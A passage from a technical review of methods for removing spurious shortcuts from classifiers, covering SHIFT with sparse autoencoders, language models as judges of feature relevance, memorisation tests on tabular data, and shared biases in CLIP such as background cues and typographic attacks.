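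The training data were short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender matched the label on every example, although the intended concept was profession. The classifier was a linear output layer on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The classifier's explanation contained 67 components. For each one, the researchers read passages of general web and book text that strongly activated it, and the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including components that promoted words associated with women. They looked at no further biographies and used no labels that separated gender from profession.

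They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The gender column shows how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50% is ideal there.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
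| 55 components chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data with true labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited and retrained classifier came within three points of one trained on labels that distinguish profession from gender. The human judgments also worked at least as well as an automatic choice that had access to the gender labels. Further training didn't bring back the shortcut, even though the training data still contained it. This was presumably because the components carrying gender information remained switched off.

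Switching off any subset of the 67 components gives a different classifier, so a person who decides whether to keep each one is in effect choosing among $2^{67}$ (about $1.5\times10^{20}$) candidates. Nobody could compare descriptions of that many classifiers, but 67 yes-or-no decisions are manageable. The method requires that the original classifier already uses the intended concept at least partly. If all of its components carried gender information, removing them would leave nothing that predicts profession.

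SHIFT also requires components with a recognisable meaning. When Marks and colleagues tried it with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up on that version. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, and the judge cannot see anything they fail to capture. The experiment was also easier than a real application because the researchers had built the dataset and knew that the shortcut was gender. The method does not require this knowledge, but a person without it might have kept some components that promote female pronouns, because those pronouns are common in biographies of nurses.

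### Replacing the human judge with a language model

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the human step. Their aim was to measure the quality of autoencoders, not to build a better classifier. They first ranked the components of an autoencoder by their effect on the biased classifier. If $w$ is the classifier's weight vector, $v_j$ the direction that component $j$ adds to the network's activity, and $\bar a_j^+$ and $\bar a_j^-$ its average activation on the two classes, the score is

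$$I_j=(v_j\cdot w)\left(\bar a_j^+-\bar a_j^-\right).$$

When profession and gender match perfectly, components for either one can score high, so the ranking cannot separate them. To tell them apart, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it four worked examples, along with the five text passages that most activated each component and the five words that the component most promoted. The model rated the component's relation to each concept from 0 to 4, and the researchers then switched off the components it rated as unrelated to the intended concept.

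The model's ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers' ratings, with a κ of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If the ratings were yes-or-no answers and both answers were equally common, these values would mean agreement on 72% and 79% of components. The researchers had adjusted the prompt by examining disagreements on 60 hand-labelled examples, so agreement on new components might be lower. The model tended to give a 0 to components that were related to a concept. In SHIFT, this mistake about profession would remove a component that the classifier should keep. Current language models may well be better judges, but these figures don't show by how much.

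The final measure is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves,

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{edited}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{true labels}}-A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on balanced data. By this formula, the human judgments in the original experiment achieved $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)$, or 86% of the possible gain in profession accuracy before further training. Karvonen and colleagues found that automated SHIFT also improved biased classifiers, both on Pythia-70M and on the larger Gemma-2-2B. Across autoencoders, the scores with and without the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81. The filter therefore made a limited difference to how the autoencoders ranked. That is useful for a benchmark, but it is not evidence that the language model judged relevance well.

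Karvonen and colleagues also proposed a faster version with no judge. It trains a separate classifier to predict gender and switches off the components it relies on most. The original method was designed to work without labelled examples that separate gender from profession, such as male nurses, but this version needs them.

Later work has mostly used the version without a judge. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applied SHIFT with autoencoders specialised in rare concepts and reported a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for a general-purpose autoencoder. It chose the components by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data. The 76.0% matches the figure Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgments, so the gap may reflect the different ways of choosing components as well as the different autoencoders. In 2026, SHIFT is used mainly as a benchmark called Spurious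 Correlation Removal. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), for example, switches off between 2 and 100 components, chosen with a classifier trained on the shortcut's labels. A high score is evidence that an autoencoder isolates the shortcut in a few components, but not that a language model could recognise those components as irrelevant.

### How the wording of a description affects the verdict

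Even an accurate description can lead a judge to choose the wrong head. The background head on Waterbirds could be described as "responds to water behind the bird" or as "responds to signs of an aquatic habitat". Both are accurate, but the second makes the head sound much more relevant to classifying waterbirds. A judge that reads only the descriptions might choose differently depending on the wording.

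*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) treats choosing which features to base a decision on in an unfamiliar situation as a separate problem from using them to decide well. In an earlier post in the same series, Armstrong, who is also one of the developers of ACE, tested a misleading description on Claude Fable 5, a recent model from Anthropic. His prompt was based on the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by producing a plucked chicken. In the prompt, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is not a real human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition.

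The model sided with the objector and assumed the fellow was human. It recognised the story of Diogenes and remarked that a plucked bird would have made a better counterexample, but it did not consider that the fellow might be a plucked bird. Armstrong acknowledges that the prompt was misleading, since "fellow" usually means a person, and says that this was the point. This was a single informal trial, with no comparison to other wordings or to human readers, many of whom would probably have made the same assumption. It shows that a capable model can reason sensibly from a description without questioning it, but not how often this happens.

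The prediction test from earlier in this section would catch some misleading descriptions but not others. Someone who believed the fellow was human would wrongly predict, for instance, that he could answer a question, and such errors would soon reveal the missing fact. But "signs of an aquatic habitat" predicts the background head's answers just as well as "water behind the bird" does, so a description can pass the test perfectly and still make a shortcut sound like a sensible basis for classification.

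A description can also be accurate only for familiar cases. An earlier post, *AI safety as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails*, calls Plato's phrase "featherless biped" a "sufficient pointer". It distinguished humans from the other things an Athenian was likely to encounter, but it stopped working once Diogenes plucked a chicken. Similarly, "responds to smiles" may fit a head on every available picture even if the head responds to visible teeth and would classify a grimace as happy.

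A user can guard against loaded wording by describing both heads in the same plain format and having the judge choose between them using several paraphrases of each description. If the choice changes with the paraphrase, the user can make the decision instead. Attaching a few pictures on which the heads disagree also helps. A user who sees a duck in a forest classified as "landbird" is unlikely to mistake the background for a sensible criterion, however the description is phrased.

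## Asking a language model which features should matter

Descriptions are easiest to judge when the features already have names, as in a table of hospital records with columns for age, blood pressure and smoking. A language model can judge which columns should matter using only their names and a description of the task. If two candidates rely on different columns, its answer is an explicit estimate of the prior odds between them.

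### Turning an answer into a prior

Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, asked GPT-3 about one feature at a time. The prompt described the prediction task, gave a few worked examples with explanations, and ended with the feature's name and a short description. The model completed it with Y for "important" or N for "not important". If $c$ is the prompt, the feature's score is

$$s=\log p(\text{Y}\mid c)-\log p(\text{N}\mid c),$$

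and the method keeps every feature whose score exceeds a threshold.

The same scores could compare two heads. Suppose that head 1 relies on feature $A$ and head 2 on feature $B$, that the user intended exactly one of these features, and that the two judgments are independent. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of Y, scaled so that Y and N add up to 1. The prior odds for head 1 are then

$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}=\exp(s_A-s_B).$$

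With a probability of 0.95 for the smile and 0.70 for the printed word, the odds are about 8 to 1 for the smile detector. Choosing a head requires this kind of comparison. Feature selection only tests whether each feature is worth keeping, so a threshold of zero would keep both and leave the choice open.

Many commercial models don't output these probabilities. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) therefore used only the text a model generates. They asked for an importance score between 0 and 1 for each feature, a ranking of all the features, or one feature at a time in a dialogue. In the dialogue, they told the model how well a classifier performed after each addition, so this method uses the training data indirectly.

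The scores a language model writes may be good enough to order features, but they are not probabilities, so a feature with twice the score of another is not necessarily twice as likely to be the intended one. GPT-4 gave the number of pregnancies a score of 0.7 as a predictor of diabetes. It first wrote that the score came partly from statistical analysis, then wrote that it had no data to analyse. GPT-3.5 gave 0.6, but the sum in its explanation came to 0.7. Jeong and colleagues found that the scores didn't consistently match any of six standard measures of importance. Asking for scores between 8 and 24 instead of 0 and 1 also changed the order of the features, though less for larger models.

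*LaMPP* (2023) describes a more direct way to combine such judgments with data. A language model rates the plausibility of each possible answer, and the ratings serve as the prior in Bayes' rule. Choi and colleagues had done something similar to decide which of two variables causes the other. An algorithm that used only the data was right for 58.7% of pairs, while GPT-3, using descriptions of the variables, was right for 83.5%. Summing the two methods' log-odds raised accuracy only to 84.5%.

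### How well names alone work

Choi and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could recognise irrelevant columns by mixing columns from pairs of unrelated public datasets. GPT-3 separated three of the mixtures completely. In a mixture of breast-cancer and census data, the census columns lowered a classifier's accuracy from 89.4% to 85.1%, and GPT-3's selection restored it to 89.4%. But GPT-3 also marked a few census columns, such as age and gender, as important for breast cancer. Although these do matter for breast cancer in general, the values came from people other than the patients, and the column names did not show this.

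The second test was to predict whether Californians commuted for more than 20 minutes. GPT-3 chose 59 of 281 features from the American Community Survey. Logistic regression reached 95% accuracy with these features, 94% with all 281 and 62% with 59 chosen at random. The LASSO, a standard method that uses the training data to set the weights of less useful features to zero, also reached 95%. An accuracy of 95% is surprisingly high for commuting times, and may be due to features that nearly reveal the answer, as a person's departure and arrival times would.

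Jeong and colleagues tested five language models on fourteen small datasets. They trained a linear model on the top 10% of features, then on about the top 20%, and so on up to all of them. They then measured the area under the resulting performance curve. The table shows this area for the seven classification tasks, where higher is better. GPT-4 scored the features one at a time from their names.

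| Task | GPT-4 | LASSO | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.756 | 0.730 | 0.697 |
| Response to bank marketing | 0.869 | 0.882 | 0.741 |
| Financial distress | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Reoffending | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Diabetes | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.727 |
| Australian car prices | 0.887 | 0.914 | 0.786 |
| YouTube subscribers | 0.847 | 0.826 | 0.695 |

GPT-4 beat random selection on all fourteen datasets, including seven where the target was a number. It beat the LASSO on only the three shown here, which is still a strong result for a method that saw no training data. On tables with about 3,000 features, GPT-4 gave the best overall results for four census tasks and did about as well as a leading data-driven method for three hospital tasks. Smaller models were less reliable. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*, Li, Tan and Liu (2024) got better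 results from giving a language model descriptions than from giving it numerical samples.

### Letting the data correct the prior

A fixed score or ranking stays wrong even if the data contradict it. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, use the data to correct the language model's suggestions. A concept bottleneck model answers a few questions about each input, such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?", and predicts the label from those answers alone. The method, BC-LLM, starts with a set of questions suggested by a language model and repeatedly tries to improve it:

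1. Drop one question from the current set.
2. Show the language model which key phrases predict the label in a random part of the data, $S$, and ask for a replacement.
3. Have the language model answer the new question for every input.
4. Use the rest of the data, $T$, to decide whether to accept the replacement.

With $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ for the sets of questions before and after the change, and $y_S$ and $y_T$ for the labels in the two parts, the probability of acceptance is

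$$\alpha=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y_T\mid y_S,q_{\text{new}})}{p(y_T\mid y_S,q_{\text{old}})}\right\}.$$

The algorithm always accepts a new question that makes the labels in $T$ more probable, and it accepts one that makes them twenty times less probable one time in twenty. The experiments use a version that considers several replacements at once. Splitting the data is a compromise, because a language model that saw no data would suggest many useless questions, and one that saw all of it would leave none for an independent check.

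A case with just two concepts shows how the correction works and when it stops. Suppose that the language model always proposes concept $a$ with probability $\rho$ and concept $b$ otherwise, without looking at the data. Let $L_a$ and $L_b$ be the probabilities of the labels under each. In the long run, the shares of time that the search spends on the two concepts have the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{L_a}{L_b}.$$

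This is the posterior-odds formula again, with the proposals as the prior. Suppose the model proposes the smile 5% of the time and the printed word 95% of the time, so the prior odds of the smile over the word are 1 to 19. At the 1% error rate used earlier, one unsmiling face with the word HAPPY across it, labelled "sad", would multiply these odds by 99, to about 5 to 1 in favor of the smile. If the training data contain no such conflict, $L_a=L_b$ and the algorithm accepts every proposal, so it spends 95% of its time on the word. Adding more faces whose expression matches the printed word would not change this.

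Feng, Kothari and colleagues prove that, with enough data, BC-LLM concentrates its probability on the concepts that best predict the label, even if the language model's prior is poor. When the spurious correlation is complete, the smile and the word are both among these concepts. The theorem doesn't constrain how the probability is divided between them, so it would still hold if BC-LLM put all of it on the word.

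Feng, Kothari and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with clinical notes, where they simulated an outcome that depended on five facts about each patient, including smoking. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the five true questions. But its results left uncertain which of several versions of the smoking question was right, and the data could hardly distinguish them. The researchers consider this uncertainty desirable, and a selector could also use it as a signal to ask a person. A result that strongly favored one version would be harder to interpret, because it might only reflect how often the language model proposed each version.

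In another experiment, the researchers hid the meaning of the labels and told the model only to find concepts that predict "Y". BC-LLM identified bird species within a family with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for a standard image network, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The researchers also suggest hiding the outcome if the language model's knowledge of it might be misleading. This is sensible when the data can show which concept is right, but when two concepts fit equally well, hiding the outcome removes the only information about what the user wanted.

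### Concept models that try to exclude shortcuts

BC-LLM looks for any concept that predicts the label. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (Kim, Wang and Qiu, 2024) presents a method that also tries to exclude shortcuts. GPT-3 lists visual features that might distinguish the classes. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, describes each training picture in a sentence, and GPT-3 extracts key words from these sentences. The method treats words that correlate strongly with the label as possible shortcuts and deletes similar features from GPT-3's list. LLaVA then answers a yes-or-no question about each remaining feature in each picture, and these answers become training data for the concept model.

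On the original Waterbirds data, the filter detected the link between landbirds and trees. The resulting classifier's worst-group accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 85.0% for a concept model trained on human annotations. On the task of distinguishing can openers from letter openers, the filter flagged "can", "person" and "opener", and removed 5 of 47 concepts. Worst-group accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training.

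However, a strong correlation with the label doesn't make a feature a shortcut, because the intended feature should correlate with it too. On HappyFaces, "smiling" and the word "HAPPY" could correlate equally well with the label, and the filter would then flag both as possible shortcuts. The filter probably worked on Waterbirds because one-sentence captions mention trees more often than the shape of a bird's bill. GPT-3 supplies the list of concepts, but a statistical rule excludes some of them without using any information about what the user intended.

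Even if every concept on the list is relevant, the classifier may still use the background. Kim and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each of 112 bird attributes fitted a picture. None of the attributes described the surroundings, so checking their names with a language model would not have revealed a problem. Yet a simple classifier could predict the background from the 112 measurements with 72.8% accuracy. When the measurements came from a concept model trained on human yes-or-no annotations instead, accuracy was 53.0%, close to chance. Worst-group accuracy was 31.6% with CLIP's measurements and 80.8% with LLaVA's answers to questions about the same attributes, although only 21% of the attributes that LLaVA reported were actually present.

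### Reasoning or recall?

A language model might choose good features because it has learned how pregnancy and diabetes are related, or because it has memorised the dataset. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) tests for memorisation by giving a model the first rows of a public table and letting it continue. If the continuation matches the real rows, the model has probably memorised them. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) found that every language model tested could name the American Community Survey, the source of the census tasks described above, when given its column names and first few rows.

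Models can also recognise a table they cannot reproduce. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), Qwen2.5-32b could not list the columns of a well-known census dataset exactly, but it named the dataset and described its uses. This familiarity may matter more for feature selection, which doesn't require rows. A model trained on a tutorial about a diabetes dataset could repeat which columns turned out to be useful.

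*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers removed every row of one class, gave the model the remaining rows, and asked it to label the removed ones. A model that relies only on the examples in the prompt should score about 0, because no example has the missing label. The language model recovered the original labels almost perfectly for breast-cancer and iris data, and largely recovered them for bank and wine data. Choi and colleagues also used breast-cancer data, and Jeong and colleagues used bank data, though perhaps in different versions.

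Another common test hides the column names. When Jeong and colleagues replaced them with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, GPT-4 did worse than random selection on 11 of the 14 datasets. On the reoffending task, its score fell to 0.622, compared with 0.769 for random selection. The names clearly matter, but the test can't show whether GPT-4 relies on what the columns mean or on memory of the dataset, because removing the names hides both the columns' meaning and the dataset's identity. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) makes the same point about its own masking test. It extended the test to six newer datasets, two of them synthetic, and concluded that memory was less likely to be the whole explanation.

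*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) varies a table's names and its data separately. One version keeps the column names but resamples each column independently, so the rows are no longer real. Another keeps the structure of the rows but renames the columns and swaps the category labels. For a selector that sees only names, paraphrasing the names might be a better test. "Pregnancies so far" means the same as "number of times pregnant" but is less likely to identify a particular dataset, especially if the columns are also reordered.

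The best evidence against recall is performance on new data. Four of the fourteen datasets that Jeong and colleagues used were published in 2023, after the training data of all five models ended. GPT-4 beat random selection on all four, and on the YouTube data it beat every data-driven method. The hospital tasks were also new, since the researchers built them from restricted-access records. Recall therefore can't explain all of the results, but it may have inflated those on older datasets. Performance on an unusual private task will probably be closer to the results on the new datasets.

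### Features without a short name

Choi and colleagues' method needs a text description of every feature, but some features have no convenient name. For example, a head might respond to a particular combination of three measurements.

A ranking can exclude these features without any evidence against them. If a method keeps the top 30% and the language model gives an obscure feature a middling score, the method drops that feature, however well it predicts the label and whether or not the user intended it. BC-LLM can also miss concepts, because it bases its proposals on short key phrases, which Feng, Kothari and colleagues acknowledge may be an incomplete summary of the input. If the language model never proposes a concept, BC-LLM cannot select it, even if it fits the data well.

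Asking a language model favours whichever head is easier to describe. Suppose one head responds to the printed word and the other to a kind of smile that people recognise but can't describe. The model might choose the first only because its description is clearer. The user could let the model answer "cannot tell" and, when it does, label a few faces.

### What predicts the label and what the user meant

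A language model that has accurate feature names and no memory of the dataset can still answer the wrong question. Choi and colleagues asked whether a feature was important for the prediction task, and Jeong and colleagues asked how important it was for predicting the outcome. Both questions are about which features usually accompany a label, but a user choosing between heads needs to know which feature the classifier should follow when the features predict different labels.

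For example, a chest drain in an X-ray is strong evidence that someone has already diagnosed a collapsed lung. In an invented set of 1,000 X-rays, 100 show a collapsed lung, and a drain is visible in 80 of these and in 18 of the other 900. A classifier that looks only for drains is right on 962 of the 1,000 X-rays, but it misses all 20 patients with an untreated collapsed lung. A language model that gives "chest drain" a high score for predicting a collapsed lung is correct about these data, but a user who relied on that score would choose the wrong head.

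The usual evaluation would not reveal the mistake. Jeong and colleagues tested each selection on data from the same source as the training data, where a drain would be just as predictive. Their good results show that language models can find predictive features, but not that they can find the intended ones. Choi and colleagues warn that a purely predictive measure may not suit every use.

A language model can use common sense to reject a shortcut that has no plausible connection to the label, such as Choi and colleagues' example of favourite colour as a predictor of commuting time. Common sense helps less when the association is real, as it is between chest drains and collapsed lungs or between water and waterbirds. A model that knows more about the world may rate these shortcuts higher.

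The same knowledge can help if the question includes the intended use. A user could ask which features a tool should rely on to find collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet had treatment. A language model could then reject chest drains because they are used to treat collapsed lungs, a fact that the labels don't contain. Jeong and colleagues added examples and background about the dataset to some prompts but still asked about prediction, so their results don't show how much stating the intended use would help.

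A general instruction to ignore the consequences of a disease would also rule out symptoms, which doctors need to make a diagnosis. The right feature depends on what the classifier is for. A hospital looking for patients who had already been treated would need the drain detector.

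## When the selector and a wrong candidate share a shortcut

Suppose the hospital does want to find collapsed lungs. A language model that rates chest drains as important and a head that detects drains will make mistakes on the same patients, so the language model will probably choose that head. The drain is a *shared shortcut*, an unintended feature that both the selector and a wrong candidate rely on. Most selector mistakes only make the choice less certain, but a shared shortcut can make the wrong head the more likely choice, no matter how many unlabelled inputs the user collects.

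### Ordinary errors and shared errors

Take two perfect heads, one for the intended concept and one for the shortcut. Suppose that the selector follows the intended concept on a share $k$ of the conflicts, follows the shortcut on a share $s$, and guesses on the rest. Its conflict accuracy is $a=k+(1-k-s)/2$, so the intended head's expected lead in agreement is

$$2a-1=k-s.$$

Guessing can shrink this lead to zero but cannot make it negative. A selector that recognises the intended concept on only 10% of the conflicts and guesses on the rest has $a=0.55$. With enough inputs, it will choose the right head. If it also follows the shortcut on 20% of the conflicts and guesses on the remaining 70%, the lead is −10 percentage points and favours the wrong head.

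With more classes, the two kinds of error look different. If there are ten classes and the selector picks a wrong one at random, its answer matches the rival head's only one time in nine, whereas an error caused by the shared shortcut matches it every time.

Reliance on a feature can also be measured directly, if someone has labelled both features. Let $P_{cg}$ be the share of inputs on which the selector outputs class 1, among those where the intended feature has value $c$ and the unintended one has value $g$, each 0 or 1. The average effects of the two features on the selector's output are

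$$E_C=\tfrac12\left[(P_{11}-P_{01})+(P_{10}-P_{00})\right],\qquad E_G=\tfrac12\left[(P_{11}-P_{10})+(P_{01}-P_{00})\right].$$

The selector and a wrong head share the shortcut if the head follows the unintended feature and $E_G>0$. Subtracting $E_G$ from $E_C$ gives $E_C-E_G=P_{10}-P_{01}$, which equals the intended head's lead when both patterns of disagreement count equally, as in the balanced score $B_i$ from the agreement procedure. A selector that shares a shortcut can therefore still choose correctly, but given enough inputs, it chooses wrongly when the shortcut affects its output more than the intended feature does.

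### CLIP's accuracy on the four Waterbirds groups

This condition can be checked for CLIP using published results on Waterbirds. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) report zero-shot accuracy for every combination of bird and background. They tested four versions of CLIP, from the small ViT-B/32 to the large ViT-H/14, all trained on the same collection of over two billion captioned web images. The first four columns of figures are their results, in percent, and the last two are calculated from those four.

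| CLIP version | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | All conflicts | Conflict groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 88.5 | 34.6 | 59.0 | 94.4 | 40.0 | 46.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.6 | 63.8 | 50.9 | 86.0 | 61.0 | 57.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 95.3 | 52.5 | 71.0 | 92.5 | 56.6 | 61.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 96.3 | 71.7 | 41.3 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Peng and colleagues' overall averages imply that about 78% of the conflicts in the test set are landbirds on water, and the "all conflicts" column uses this mix. Given a perfect bird head and a perfect background head, ViT-B/32 would choose the background head because it agrees with that head on 60% of the conflicts. The other three versions would choose the bird head.

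All four versions share the shortcut to some degree. In the smaller model, ViT-B/32, the background affects the answers more than the bird does. Its share of "waterbird" answers is on average 45 points higher on water than on land, but only 38 points higher for waterbirds than for landbirds. In ViT-L/14, the bird has the larger effect, at 56 points compared with 32 for the background.

Worst-group accuracy, which most papers report, would be misleading here. ViT-H/14 is right on only 41.3% of waterbirds on land, worse than guessing, yet it has the highest conflict accuracy of the four because it does well on the much larger group of landbirds on water. If accuracy is above 50% on both conflict groups, as for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, the right head wins whatever their proportions. If it is below 50% on one group, the result depends on the accuracy on the other group and on the proportions of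 the two.

Changing the proportions of the two conflict groups can reverse the result. If three quarters of the conflicts in an unlabelled collection were waterbirds on land, the conflict accuracy of ViT-H/14 would fall to 48.9% and it would switch to the background head, while that of ViT-B/32 would rise to 52.9% and it would switch to the bird head. Weighting the two groups equally removes this dependence. ViT-B/32 then still favours the background head, but by only 6 points, while the other versions favour the bird head by 13 to 24. Requiring a lead of 10 points would therefore give three right choices and one abstention. With a plain count in the original mix, ViT-B/32 would favour the wrong head by 20 points, so the same threshold would not prevent the mistake.

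Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give only average and worst-group accuracies. Their worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds was 27.6%, compared with 52.5% in the table above. Different pretraining data or prompts could explain the gap, so results for one set of weights and prompts may not hold for CLIP in general. Which head the 27.6% would favor also depends on which group was worst. If it was landbirds on water, conflict accuracy with the test set's mix would be below one half even if every waterbird on land were classified correctly. If it was waterbirds on land, 57% accuracy on landbirds on water would be enough to choose the bird head.

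The result is closer with the figures in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), where CLIP was right on 53.4% of landbirds on water and 50.7% of waterbirds on land. Its conflict accuracy is 52.8% when the two groups are weighted as in the test set. CLIP would choose the bird head given the whole test set, but with a sample of 100 conflicts it would fail to choose it about a third of the time.

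Peng and colleagues also ran tests on UrbanCars, whose pictures combine a car, a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and both the background and the second object can be shortcuts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| CLIP version | Everything matches | Only the background conflicts | Only the second object conflicts |
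|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 79.6 | 36.4 | 75.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.0 | 37.2 | 70.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 73.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | 84.0 | 34.4 | 68.4 |

On pictures where only the background conflicts, all four versions would choose a head that detects backgrounds over one that detects cars. On pictures where only the second object conflicts, they would correctly choose the car head over one that detects that object. The figures leave out pictures where both features conflict with the car, and accuracy on those is probably lower. The largest model does no better than the smallest when only the background conflicts. Part of the reason may be that "urban car" is a vague description, which makes the intended feature's effect small and the shortcut's effect large.

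### Writing in the picture

On HappyFaces, the rival feature is a printed word, and CLIP has a well-documented tendency to classify pictures by the writing in them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that Goh and colleagues (2021) found that a handwritten label on an object made CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named. Researchers call this a *typographic attack*. Every picture in the HappyFaces disagreement set is a typographic attack on the selector, because the word contradicts the expression.

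On SCAM, a later benchmark of real photographs, such attacks lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%, as *Not What You Asked For* reports. Artificially added text had similar effects to handwriting, so the printed words of HappyFaces should count as a realistic attack. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder, which pass information about the writing into the image embedding. Switching them off raised accuracy on ImageNet pictures with added text by up to 22.06%, depending on the model, and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary ones.

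The tests have also become more varied. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a collection of 171 pictures by Materzyńska and colleagues (2022), in which the misleading words are on sticky notes. Its own test set adds text to 5,000 ImageNet pictures as neon signs, speech balloons, street signs, watermarks and other writing found in ordinary scenes.

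These tests mostly concern objects, and no published study seems to have measured CLIP's conflict accuracy on HappyFaces. What follows is therefore an inference. Let $c$ be CLIP's accuracy at judging expressions when there is no writing, and $w$ the share of faces on which the word overrides the expression, assumed to be the same for easy and hard faces. On the disagreement set, the word is always wrong for a user who wants expressions, so

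$$a=(1-w)\,c.$$

With $c=0.9$, CLIP chooses the smile detector as long as the word overrides fewer than 44% of the faces. If the average drop in SCAM means 26 percentage points and applies here, $w$ is about 0.29 and $a$ is 0.64, so an average model would choose correctly even with an attack on every picture. But if CLIP judges expressions with only 70% accuracy, the same $w$ gives a conflict accuracy of just under 50%, and CLIP would choose the word reader.

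The problem could be worse on HappyFaces than on average. A smile is a subtler cue than an object's shape, and the word is written across the face. With the class names "happy" and "sad", the written word also exactly matches the one in the prompt. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which uses 579 attack texts taken from ImageNet's class names, measures both *untargeted* success, where the model gives any wrong answer, and *targeted* success, where it gives the written one. Only targeted success helps the word reader, but with two classes the only wrong answer is the written one, so the two measures are the same.

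The user can influence $w$ through the wording of the description. For example, "A photo of a smiling person" is close in meaning to the printed word but doesn't contain it. Dreyer and colleagues found that adding a template such as "an image of" was effective against writing in pictures. We don't know whether this would be enough for HappyFaces. A few dozen labelled conflicts would give a direct estimate of $a$, but the user could use those labels to choose the head without CLIP.

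### Where the sharing comes from

CLIP learns from captions, which usually name the main object and leave out the surroundings. A photograph of a duck on a lake may have the caption "a duck". If ducks appear on lakes in most of the training pictures, CLIP can match the picture to the caption partly through the lake. Ye and colleagues define the resulting bias by a comparison of probabilities. Let $v$ be the picture, $u$ the class description and $u_s$ a description of the background. The model is biased if

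$$p(u\mid v)\approx p(u\mid v,u_s),$$

with a similar condition for the picture given the text. Adding the background to what the model takes into account hardly changes anything, because it already associates that background with both the picture and the class.

Peng and colleagues analyse how training produces this association. They split the image embedding into a part for the object, $e_x$, a part for the background, $e_z$, and a part for their interaction, $r_{xz}$. Leaving out scaling and a small remainder, the similarity to a class description $t_c$ is

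$$S_c=\langle e_x,v(t_c)\rangle+\langle e_z,v(t_c)\rangle+\langle r_{xz},v(t_c)\rangle.$$

The second term lets the background raise the score for a class even when the object is absent. When the object and background suggest different classes, the interaction term is small because the combination is rare. CLIP then misclassifies the picture if the background favours the wrong class by more than the object favours the right one.

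They measure co-occurrence by pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(x,z)=\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}.$$

If 1% of pictures show a duck, 10% show a lake and 0.8% show both, the combination is eight times as common as it would be by chance, and the PMI is $\ln 8\approx2.1$. Their derivation shows that training pulls the background part of the embedding towards the description of any object that often appears with that background. In photographs of men and women with everyday objects, CLIP's accuracy gap between the sexes varied with the PMI between each sex and the objects. The gap was 6.0 points for ViT-B/32 and 1.4 for ViT-H/14, so this bias, unlike the one on UrbanCars, was smaller in the larger model.

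The same association can reach the heads through a shared image encoder. If a user trains the heads on CLIP's image features, the heads receive the same information about the background as the selector, whose zero-shot predictions also start from those features. *FairerCLIP* (2024) found that CLIP's features for Waterbirds depended more on the background than on the bird in both versions tested. One of its two measures of dependence gave 0.239 for the background and 0.185 for the bird with ViT-L/14, and 0.382 and 0.142 with ResNet-50, an older type of encoder. The background would therefore be easy for a head to learn from these features.

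Using a different encoder for the heads removes that link, but the two encoders may still be linked through their training data. If both were trained on web photographs, both training sets contain many ducks on lakes, and possibly many of the same pictures. Even a head trained from scratch can share the selector's shortcut if its labelled pictures are ordinary photographs, because ducks live near water and any collection of such photographs will contain the correlation.

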